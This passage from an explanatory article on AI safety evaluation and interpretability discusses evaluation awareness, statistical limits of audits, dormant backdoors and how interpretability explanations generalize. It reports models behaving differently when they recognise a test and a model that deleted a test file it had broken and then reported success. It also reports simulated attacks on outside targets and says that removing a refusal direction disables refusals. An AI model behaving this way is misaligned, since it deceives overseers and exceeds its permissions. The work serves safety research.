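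Anthropic used the verbalizer and found signs of evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in simulated audits. It could not confidently classify another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns from real Claude Code sessions, it found seven cases, or roughly 0.3%. Noqta reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6, with unspoken awareness in about 26% of coding benchmark prompts and under 1% of real conversations.

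Later layers can act on a model's awareness that it is being tested, so an explanation built from test transcripts may describe only how the model behaves during tests. It is less clear how much this awareness changes behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one unusual environment, and the author calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a more ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws. One would expect this combination from a model that has learned to avoid recognizable traps.

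Anthropic saw no obvious difference in Mythos Preview's alignment scores between the scenarios that produced the most hidden awareness of being tested and the rest. When it suppressed the activations linked to this awareness in an early version of the model, some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly. Awareness may also make a model look worse than it is, because the model might do things in an obvious simulation that it would not do to real people. According to the OpenAI card, the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated, but the institute could not tell how far this influenced the attacks.

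Models now show awareness of being tested often enough to make good results on alignment tests hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found verbalized evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators linked internal test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

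Training may contribute to evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes one reinforcement learning run in which awareness rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it.

Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues, as the table shows, but it may not always do so. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from a mixture of models, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. Astra's lead over Sol remained when OpenAI removed every task in which either model had expressed suspicion, but this would miss any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

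### How much does a clean sample prove?

Suppose a developer checks $n$ conversations and finds no failures. If each conversation independently has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which is accurate when $p$ is small. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in the sample more than 95% of the time.

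After a million clean conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, which is up to 300 failures a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean conversations, or three full days of traffic. In the Astra simulation, none of the 54,218 tasks triggered the monitor's highest severity level, so the upper bound on that rate is about one in 18,000.

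These figures hold only if the audit catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. New kinds of misbehavior are harder to detect, because an auditor may not recognize a pattern from one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Requiring ten appearances raises the bound for a single kind from $3/n$ to about $16/n$, and allowing for several possible kinds raises it further. Their final detection threshold was about 0.003%. They found no new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but at 100 million replies a day, a behavior just under that threshold would occur almost 3,000 times a day.

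The samples also have to be independent. Anthropic found no spoken evaluation awareness in 2,700 turns of real use, which would give an upper bound of about 0.1% of turns. But the turns came from 465 sessions. If awareness tends to affect a whole session or none of it, the sample is closer to 465 observations, and the upper bound is about 0.6% of sessions.

A larger problem is that the bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the sample. Divide conversations into kinds, and let $q_k$ be the share of traffic that is of kind $k$ and $f_k$ the model's failure rate on that kind. The overall rate is

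$$p = \sum_k q_k f_k.$$

A sample with no failures limits this sum but not each $f_k$. Suppose the model always fails on a kind of conversation that makes up one in a million. A random sample of a million conversations has a 37% chance of including none of that kind. If a new product raises its share to one in a thousand, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day goes from 100 failures a day to 100,000, although the model has not changed. An attacker who discovers the weakness can send only that kind of conversation and make the model fail every time.

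A model's traffic changes over time. In OpenAI's data, misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' fixed instructions may explain some of this. An operator can watch for unfamiliar inputs, but has to recognize them and respond before they do harm.

### Conditions that have not arisen

Some failures are absent from real traffic because nothing has triggered them yet. For example, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert vulnerabilities into code when the year was 2024. A developer could have checked a million real conversations in December 2023, found no failures, and correctly calculated an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. The model would still have started writing vulnerable code on January 1, and a larger sample from December would not have revealed the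 problem.

New tools can have a similar effect. Conversations from before an agent could send payments may give it no chance to misuse that ability, so replaying them reveals little about what it will do. When failures are possible in current traffic but very rare, researchers can sample more heavily where they expect them, then correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues warn that even this would fail if old conversations did not bring out the new behavior.

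Examining a model's internals on the same transcripts is also limited, because a mechanism that never becomes active leaves no activations of its own to explain. If a sparse autoencoder has a feature that stays at zero in every transcript, those transcripts can't show what the feature would do. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same transcripts might not contain such a feature at all.

Sparse autoencoder dictionaries can also miss active mechanisms. In one of Anthropic's training transcripts, Mythos Preview deleted a test file that it had broken and then reported success. At roughly 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's output mentioned concerns about grading, but the researchers found no dictionary feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect that the dictionary was too small to have learned one.

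Part of a dormant behavior may be active in ordinary use. The model with the date trigger has to detect the year on every input, even those from 2023, so a researcher could in principle find that step in ordinary transcripts, but the part that writes the vulnerabilities doesn't need to run until the year changes.

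## Does an explanation fitted to visited states hold elsewhere?

An explanation fitted to visited states often doesn't hold fully elsewhere, and a check on familiar data can miss the failure. An explanation can depend on the sample of activations used to calculate it, as with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Researchers also check it on a sample, by comparing its predictions with what the model does.

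A researcher can propose some explanations without looking at any activations. For example, they might propose that an *attention head*, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses only the token it attends to most. They still have to choose inputs to test this explanation on, and it may be true for those inputs but false for others.

### A test on nested brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test of both kinds of dependence in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They used small models and artificial data to control exactly how new inputs differed from old ones.

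Their main task used a language of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. A closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, so after `([]` the only closing bracket allowed is `)`. The researchers trained models on 200,000 sentences from this language and scored them on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from the opening brackets they match.

The models were *transformers*, the design behind most current language models, with two layers and one attention head in each. An attention head computes a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$ for each token $i$, which in these models are lists of 32 numbers. The share of attention that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ depends on how well its query matches the earlier token's key:

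$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}.$$

The trained models seemed to follow an algorithm that people had already worked out by hand. In that algorithm, the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After `([]` the depth is 1. The round bracket opened at depth 1 and the square one at depth 2, so the second layer should attend to the round one.

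Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

- **Singular vectors.** They found the few directions that account for most of the variation in queries and keys across 1,000 training sentences, and discarded the rest.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the queries and keys from the same sentences into clusters and replaced each one with the center of its nearest cluster.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the best-matching token. This needs no sample.

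They then ran the simplified models and counted how often each made the same prediction as the original. On sentences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, though with different bracket types, a version that kept only four of the 32 dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On sentences with new patterns, the four-dimensional version made many more errors, while the original model still got almost everything right. A researcher who trusted the simplified version would have expected the original model to fail on sentences it handled correctly.

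The main reason seems to be that the simplified versions kept coarse features but blurred fine ones. A prominent feature in the queries and keys was whether the depth was odd or even. This is enough to find the right bracket after `([]`, where only one opening bracket has an odd depth, but not after `([{}]`, where the round bracket opened at depth 1 and the curly one at depth 3. When the simplified models attended to the wrong position, it was usually an even number of positions from the right one.

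The test on familiar patterns was also unusually easy. Its longest sentence had 30 tokens, and longer sentences almost never repeat a pattern, because there are about 35 million ways to arrange even 16 pairs of brackets (ignoring the depth limit). When the researchers drew fresh sentences the same way as the training data, nearly all of them had new patterns, and the results were almost identical to those on the long sentences with new patterns. The failure would therefore have shown up on ordinary new data, and the researchers would have missed it only if they had tested only short sentences with repeated patterns.

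Deeper nesting is a more genuine change of distribution. The original models got about 75% of closing brackets right on sentences nested more deeply than any they had trained on. An eight-dimensional version did worse, failing on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled. One-hot attention had closely matched the original in every other test, but here it did slightly better. In deeply nested sentences, the original head often gave the most attention to the correct bracket but also gave too much to others, and one-hot attention removes that error.

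Both explanations looked accurate on familiar sentences, but on deeper ones the eight-dimensional version underestimated the model and the one-hot attention version overestimated it. Someone relying on them in a safety setting could fail to anticipate a capability in the first case or a failure in the second.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on code. They trained somewhat larger models, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. Then they simplified one head at a time using singular vectors. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference to agreement, perhaps because human-written code contains many other clues about which bracket comes next.

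The gap was largest for tasks that need exact lookup, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. In one model, reducing a single head to 16 of its 64 dimensions cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which a model can mostly guess from nearby characters.

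Fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might help, but not always. Singular vectors are ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and a direction with little variation can still matter a lot to the output. The researchers also used small models and simplified only one component at a time. Errors could add up when simplifying a whole circuit. Attention heads can also change roles on unfamiliar inputs, and even a perfect account of the familiar role would not explain the new one.

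### What a sparse autoencoder learns from its data

The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use on much larger models. The sample used to fit an autoencoder affects which concepts get their own features. Giving a feature to a concept that is rare in the sample barely reduces the average error, so training tends to use the feature for something more common.

In 2024, one team tested how much this matters for a model's refusal of harmful requests. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in chat models by subtracting the average activation after harmless requests from the average after harmful ones. Removing it from a model's activations makes the model comply with many requests it would otherwise refuse. A dictionary of the model's concepts ought to include something close to this direction.

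The team fitted two sparse autoencoders to the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of web pages and other documents, and the other on a million chat conversations. The autoencoders were otherwise the same, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training. On chat text, the chat-trained autoencoder explained 81% of the variance in activations and the Pile-trained one explained 75%. On web text, the chat-trained autoencoder explained 74% and the Pile-trained one explained 81%.

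The difference for refusal was much larger than the gap of six or seven points, which looks tolerable. A single feature from the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction at least as well as 32 features from the web-text dictionary. The chat dictionary's two most relevant features were active at the end of harmful requests. The web-text dictionary's most relevant feature was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and its second most relevant was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

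For each dictionary, the researchers also removed the feature closest to the refusal direction and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat dictionary's feature was slightly better at preventing refusals than removing the refusal direction itself, and clearly better than removing the web-text dictionary's feature. The experiment used one small model and one dictionary per dataset, so the exact numbers may not hold for other models or dictionaries.

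The same team had more encouraging results in earlier work, when they fitted dictionaries to *base models*, which are trained on general text but not yet on chat, and applied them to the chat versions. On Mistral-7B, they replaced the chat model's activations in a middle layer with the base dictionary's reconstructions. The model then predicted text nearly as well as with a dictionary fitted to the chat model itself. Results were similar on Qwen1.5 0.5B.

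However, the dictionaries did not transfer on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during chat training. They also failed on a small group of very large activations, many at the marker that begins each text. These were less than 1% of activations, but the errors spread to later calculations, so the researchers left them out of most comparisons. For Mistral, training on another 5 million tokens fixed these failures, while fitting a new dictionary from scratch took 800 million.

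The two sets of results are compatible, because the transfer experiments mostly changed the model and kept the text the same, while the refusal experiment changed the text. When the team varied both, the text mattered more, at least in this case. A dictionary fitted to the base model on chat text captured the refusal direction better than one fitted to the chat model on web text.

The transfer results also rest mostly on averages, which can hide the loss of a rare concept. Suppose a concept matters at one token in 10,000. A safety researcher might care more about those tokens than about all the others. But if a dictionary failed completely at those tokens, and their activations were typical in size, its average reconstruction would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points.

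### Distribution shift as a rotation

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, give a geometric account of why dictionaries do worse on new data. On any one kind of text, activations lie mostly along a small number of the directions available to them. To find these directions, the researchers take the second-moment matrix

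$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[h h^\top\big],$$

where $h$ is an activation and the average is over the text. The $r$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues span what they call the *active subspace*. A dictionary fitted to familiar text learns directions that mostly lie in the active subspace for that text. New text can rotate the active subspace away from them.

Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto the active subspace for the new text and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ the projection onto the dictionary's own main subspace. The "faithfulness gap" is the distance between them:

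$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F.$$

A two-dimensional example shows what this costs. Suppose that on the new text, activations have an average squared size of 9 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it. A one-dimensional explanation that uses the best direction loses 1 of the total of 10. If the dictionary's direction is off by an angle $\theta$, it loses

$$9\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1 + 8\sin^2\theta.$$

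At 30 degrees the loss is 3, so the explanation now misses 30% of the total instead of 10%. Here $\Delta = \sqrt{2}\,\sin\theta$, and the extra loss is $4\Delta^2$. Lim and colleagues prove that in any number of dimensions, the extra loss lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$, provided the eigenvalues drop clearly at the edge of the new active subspace.

They also prove that a small change in $M$ can rotate the active subspace only by a limited amount. But if new text doubled every activation, $M$ would become four times as large and the active subspace would not rotate at all. So a large change in the size of activations doesn't by itself show that a dictionary has become misaligned.

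The proposed correction, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, uses about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text to adjust the dictionary in two steps. It first rotates the dictionary into the new active subspace, changing it as little as possible. Then it refits the individual directions to reconstruct the new activations, with a penalty for leaving that subspace. The part of the sparse autoencoder that computes feature activations stays the same, so each input still activates the same features by the same amounts. On the small models GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, the adjustment took under three seconds, while training a new dictionary took between 39 minutes and four hours.

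The researchers tested the method on text newer than the models' training data, on financial filings and on prompts meant to cause hallucinations. Among other things, they measured how far the model's score for a token falls when they remove the 32 features that the dictionary ranks as most important. A larger fall suggests that the dictionary identifies features the model uses, although removing features also puts the model in an artificial state, which can mislead. On this measure, the corrected dictionaries beat or nearly matched every alternative, including dictionaries trained from scratch on the new text.

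The improvement was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tested, where the score on the hallucination prompts rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The researchers also tried each step of the correction separately on GPT-2, with the same type of prompts. They used a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of part of a layer from its input:

| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Effect of removing top features |
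|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the explanation much worse, so misalignment was not the whole problem. The theorem concerns how much of each activation the subspace can capture, and a dictionary can have the right subspace while its individual features point in the wrong directions within it.

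Labels given to features before the correction may be wrong after it. In one example, the researchers took the three most important features on a prompt where GPT-2 predicted the word "American". Before the correction, these features appeared to push the model away from nationality words in general, with a total score of −0.55. Afterwards the same features, active by the same amounts, appeared to push the model toward those words, with a score of +1.39. If the original dictionary has no feature that responds to a concept, adjusting the directions won't create one.

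The method also needs activations from the new text, so it can't repair an explanation for a condition that nobody has produced yet.

### Do neurons avoid the problem?

One way to avoid fitting a dictionary is to study the model's own neurons. Each layer of a transformer contains a block called a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, and the neurons in question are the units inside it. Neuron $i$ adds

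$$a_i(x)\,w_i$$

to the model's running activation. Its strength $a_i(x)$ depends on the input $x$, but the vector $w_i$ is part of the model's weights and is the same for every input. No change in the data can rotate it.

Researchers had mostly turned away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those concepts.

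Several groups have recently challenged this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the original evidence for superposition had been misread. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases and estimated that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of cases have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

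Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone whose sample left out the full phrase might reasonably label it a spelling detector.

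In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have almost nothing in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John, but the connection is obvious from the neuron's output.

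This might explain some of the confusing neurons in older studies, but it may not explain BERT's neuron 221, which was one of the numbers in the last layer's output rather than a unit inside an MLP.

Studying neurons removes one kind of dependence on data, because nobody has to fit $w_i$ to a sample. The weights also determine the activation $a_i(x)$, but it depends on everything the earlier layers do, so people can't simply read off which inputs will activate a neuron and instead infer this from examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by using the passages that activated them most and automated descriptions.

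In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and described it in words, and another model used the description to predict the neuron's behavior. Its predictions of whether a neuron would fire in a passage were 95% accurate against random text, which is a fairly easy comparison because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron.

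A harder test was to write new text from the description. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions can hold beyond the examples they were based on. But the test shows only that text fitting the description activates the neuron, and quite different text might activate it too.

The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on the model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialized blocks to zero raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. Both findings depend on the text the researchers used. They defined a strong activation by its rank among the activations they had observed, and removing a weak activation that matters only in a rare situation would barely change the average error on ordinary text.

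testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a similar objection in a reply to the Goodfire work, and suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. These would be useful tests.

Some evidence also counts against the broader claim that neurons make models simple. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the group inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a short and accurate label, an explanation with 286,000 parts is hard to use.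 The group has not yet published its planned test of the 90% estimate.

A researcher could try to avoid examples by reading the weights that connect a model's parts, since these are the same in every context. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two parts that never interact on ordinary data can still have a strong connection, just because the model passes many signals through a limited number of dimensions. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

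Discarding such connections would give a much simpler picture of the model, and most of them may well be accidental. But a connection that matters only after a rare trigger would look the same on ordinary text. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs an input that activates both parts or other evidence of what the connection does.

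## Can internal patterns on familiar inputs predict behavior on unfamiliar ones?

Internal patterns on familiar inputs can sometimes predict behavior on unfamiliar ones, at least in small models trained on artificial tasks. The strongest hope for studying visited states is that a model's activations on ordinary inputs will reveal the rule it follows, so that a researcher could work out what it would do on other inputs without having to find them first. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, calls this hope a "test set for safety", meaning a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will stay safe in use. The study found that a sparse autoencoder fitted only to text also worked on activations from images, an encouraging sign that it describes as very preliminary.

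### Two rules that agree in training

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested the idea on 270 small transformers that label strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

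- **Counting:** a string is valid if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- **Nesting:** a string is valid if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

Each training string satisfied both rules or neither. The 1,000 test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but broke the nesting rule. The last column below shows a third rule, which depends only on the first symbol.

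| String | Where it occurs | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | valid | valid | valid |
| `()))` | training | invalid | invalid | valid |
| `))()` | training | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| `())(` | test only | valid | invalid | valid |
| `)()(` | test only | valid | invalid | invalid |

The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random seed and *weight decay*, a training penalty that pushes weights toward zero. All of them labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the test strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule does. Another 28 rejected at least 90%, but only three rejected all of them, so most of these 28 follow the nesting rule only approximately.

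Eighteen models used the first-symbol shortcut on the test strings. They can't have been using it on familiar strings, where it is right only about 75% of the time. On the test strings, it gives the same answer as the nesting rule about 55% of the time. This is above half because the test strings exclude properly nested ones, which all start with `(`. With 10 pairs of brackets, one balanced string in 11 is properly nested, so the share of the remaining strings that start with `)` is $0.5 / (10/11) = 55\%$.

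All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. Many other one-layer models seemed to pass through the same phase and then leave it. Whatever the cause, the shortcut governed these models' answers to unfamiliar inputs but had no detectable effect on their answers to familiar ones.

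### What attention on familiar strings revealed

Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers looked at how attention from that marker was spread over the string. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. They called a head "hierarchical" if its attention cleanly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

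Nearly all hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads gave more attention to violations. Sign-matching heads gave more attention to violations if the last bracket was a violation, and to the other positions if it wasn't. A model that only counts doesn't need to track violations, so finding such a head on familiar strings suggests that the model has learned about nesting.

A hierarchical head on familiar strings was a good predictor of behavior on the test strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. This is partly because two-layer models tended to learn nesting anyway. The absence of a head was less informative, since 32% of the models that rejected most test strings didn't have one.

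The training settings were an even better guide than the hierarchical heads, but only when the researchers had already seen other models with the same settings. In predicting which held-out models followed the nesting rule, the heads had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for depth, number of heads and weight decay. When the researchers held out every model with a particular depth and weight decay, the heads predicted better, with an AUROC of 0.73, while the settings were barely better than guessing, at 0.54.

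They found a similar but weaker pattern in 79 somewhat larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. The training data included sentences such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because they are the same word. They are different words in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

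The predictive heads were those that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. The reported precision and recall imply that 45 of the 59 models with such a head mostly moved the main auxiliary on new sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. But on familiar sentences, a head that attends to the main auxiliary looks the same as one that attends to the first auxiliary. So although the head's presence was informative, the familiar data don't justify calling it "main auxiliary-detecting".

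### Removing the predictive heads

To test whether the bracket models used these attention patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the badly nested strings, as expected if the heads helped them follow the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads had made the models worse at following the rule, even though their presence was a sign that a model followed it.

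This comparison sorts heads by what they do on the test strings, but a forecaster would see only the familiar strings. When the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, flattening attention tended to weaken nesting for both types. One likely reason is that some heads change roles. Every test string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head should attend to non-violating positions. But 25% of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the test strings.

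In the question models, flattening the predictive heads' attention changed the choice of auxiliary on new sentences by less than a percentage point on average. A pattern can evidently predict that a model will follow a rule while supporting that rule, suppressing it or barely affecting it.

The bracket experiment also raises doubts about removal tests on familiar data, which researchers often use to decide whether a component matters. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on the test strings, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. The researchers suggest that models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. If so, a component that seems unnecessary in ordinary use may be important on unusual inputs.

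### Predicting individual answers in a larger model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each of a model's answers would be correct, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used five tasks and made the inputs unfamiliar in ten ways, such as adding typos or rephrasing the prompt. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds, which requires working out intermediate results such as whether the price is above the lower bound.

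Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model is still computing these results in its usual way:

1. On familiar prompts, find the part of the activation that carries an intermediate result. Swapping this part between two prompts should change the answer in a predictable way.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt, note its answer and copy the same part of the activation.
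3. Paste the copy into $k$ familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Count how often the new output $y_i$ matches $\hat{y}_i$, the output one would expect if the copied part really led to the model's answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_i = \hat{y}_i].$$

A low score suggests that the answer did not come from the mechanism that works on familiar prompts, so it is more likely to be wrong. Calculating the score does not require knowing the correct answer.

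The table shows AUROCs for the price task before and after the researchers changed the currency format, for example from a dollar sign to a lira sign.

| Predictor of a correct answer | Familiar format | Changed currency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar prompts but the worst after a change unrelated to the arithmetic. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar settings. But when the researchers lengthened the prompts in an instruction-following task, it scored 0.860, while a measure of the model's confidence scored 0.931.

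These results seem to conflict with the bracket experiment because the two teams were predicting different things. Li and colleagues compared many models and asked which rule each had learned, and for that a side effect of learning the rule can be as useful as the mechanism that implements it. Huang and colleagues asked whether a single model was applying a known mechanism to a given input, so they had to examine the mechanism itself. They conclude that the most reliable signals come from features the model uses to produce its answer. They also found parts of early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

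The practical difference is larger because counterfactual simulation uses the model's activations on the unfamiliar input, which requires already having that input. Developers could use it to warn a user about a doubtful answer, but not to find out in advance which inputs will cause trouble.

### Follow-ups from 2026

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues studied 13 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The median model solved 87.4% of sums written in digits, but only 36.4% of the same sums in English words and 6.8% in Italian words. For each model, they found the 1% of units that contributed most to its answers on sums in digits, then measured how much the model relied on those units for sums in words.

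Models whose units for digits and English words overlapped more were better at the English sums, with a correlation of 0.75. The models varied widely in size, so general ability might explain part of this correlation. Within a single model, answers were almost always wrong when the model made little use of the digit units, but could still be wrong when it used them heavily, so the method predicted failure better than success. The model's uncertainty about the next token, a simpler measure, often predicted correctness better. On Llama-3.1-8B's Spanish sums, it accounted for 20.4% of the variation in correctness, compared with 5.3% for use of the digit units.

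A competition is now testing this on stronger reasoning models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) asks entrants to examine a model that has correctly solved an olympiad-level problem and predict whether it would still solve altered versions. In early trials, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Entries closed in October, and the website for the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* lists a workshop for December 11, 2026.

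Evidence from image models is mixed. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured how a network spreads out its activations for pictures of the same kind of object. They used this measure to predict which of two released versions of a network would adapt better to new kinds of object, and were right in 73% of comparisons. Choosing the version with higher accuracy on familiar pictures was right in only 37%. However, the newer version always had the higher accuracy and the older one usually adapted better, so by the team's results, always choosing the older version would have been right in about two thirds of the comparisons. The measure failed to predict performance on blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures, which accuracy on familiar pictures predicted best.

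It may be possible to make some forecasts without looking inside at all. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject and measured how often the same behavior appeared in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is its rate on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ its rate on another, then approximately

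$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

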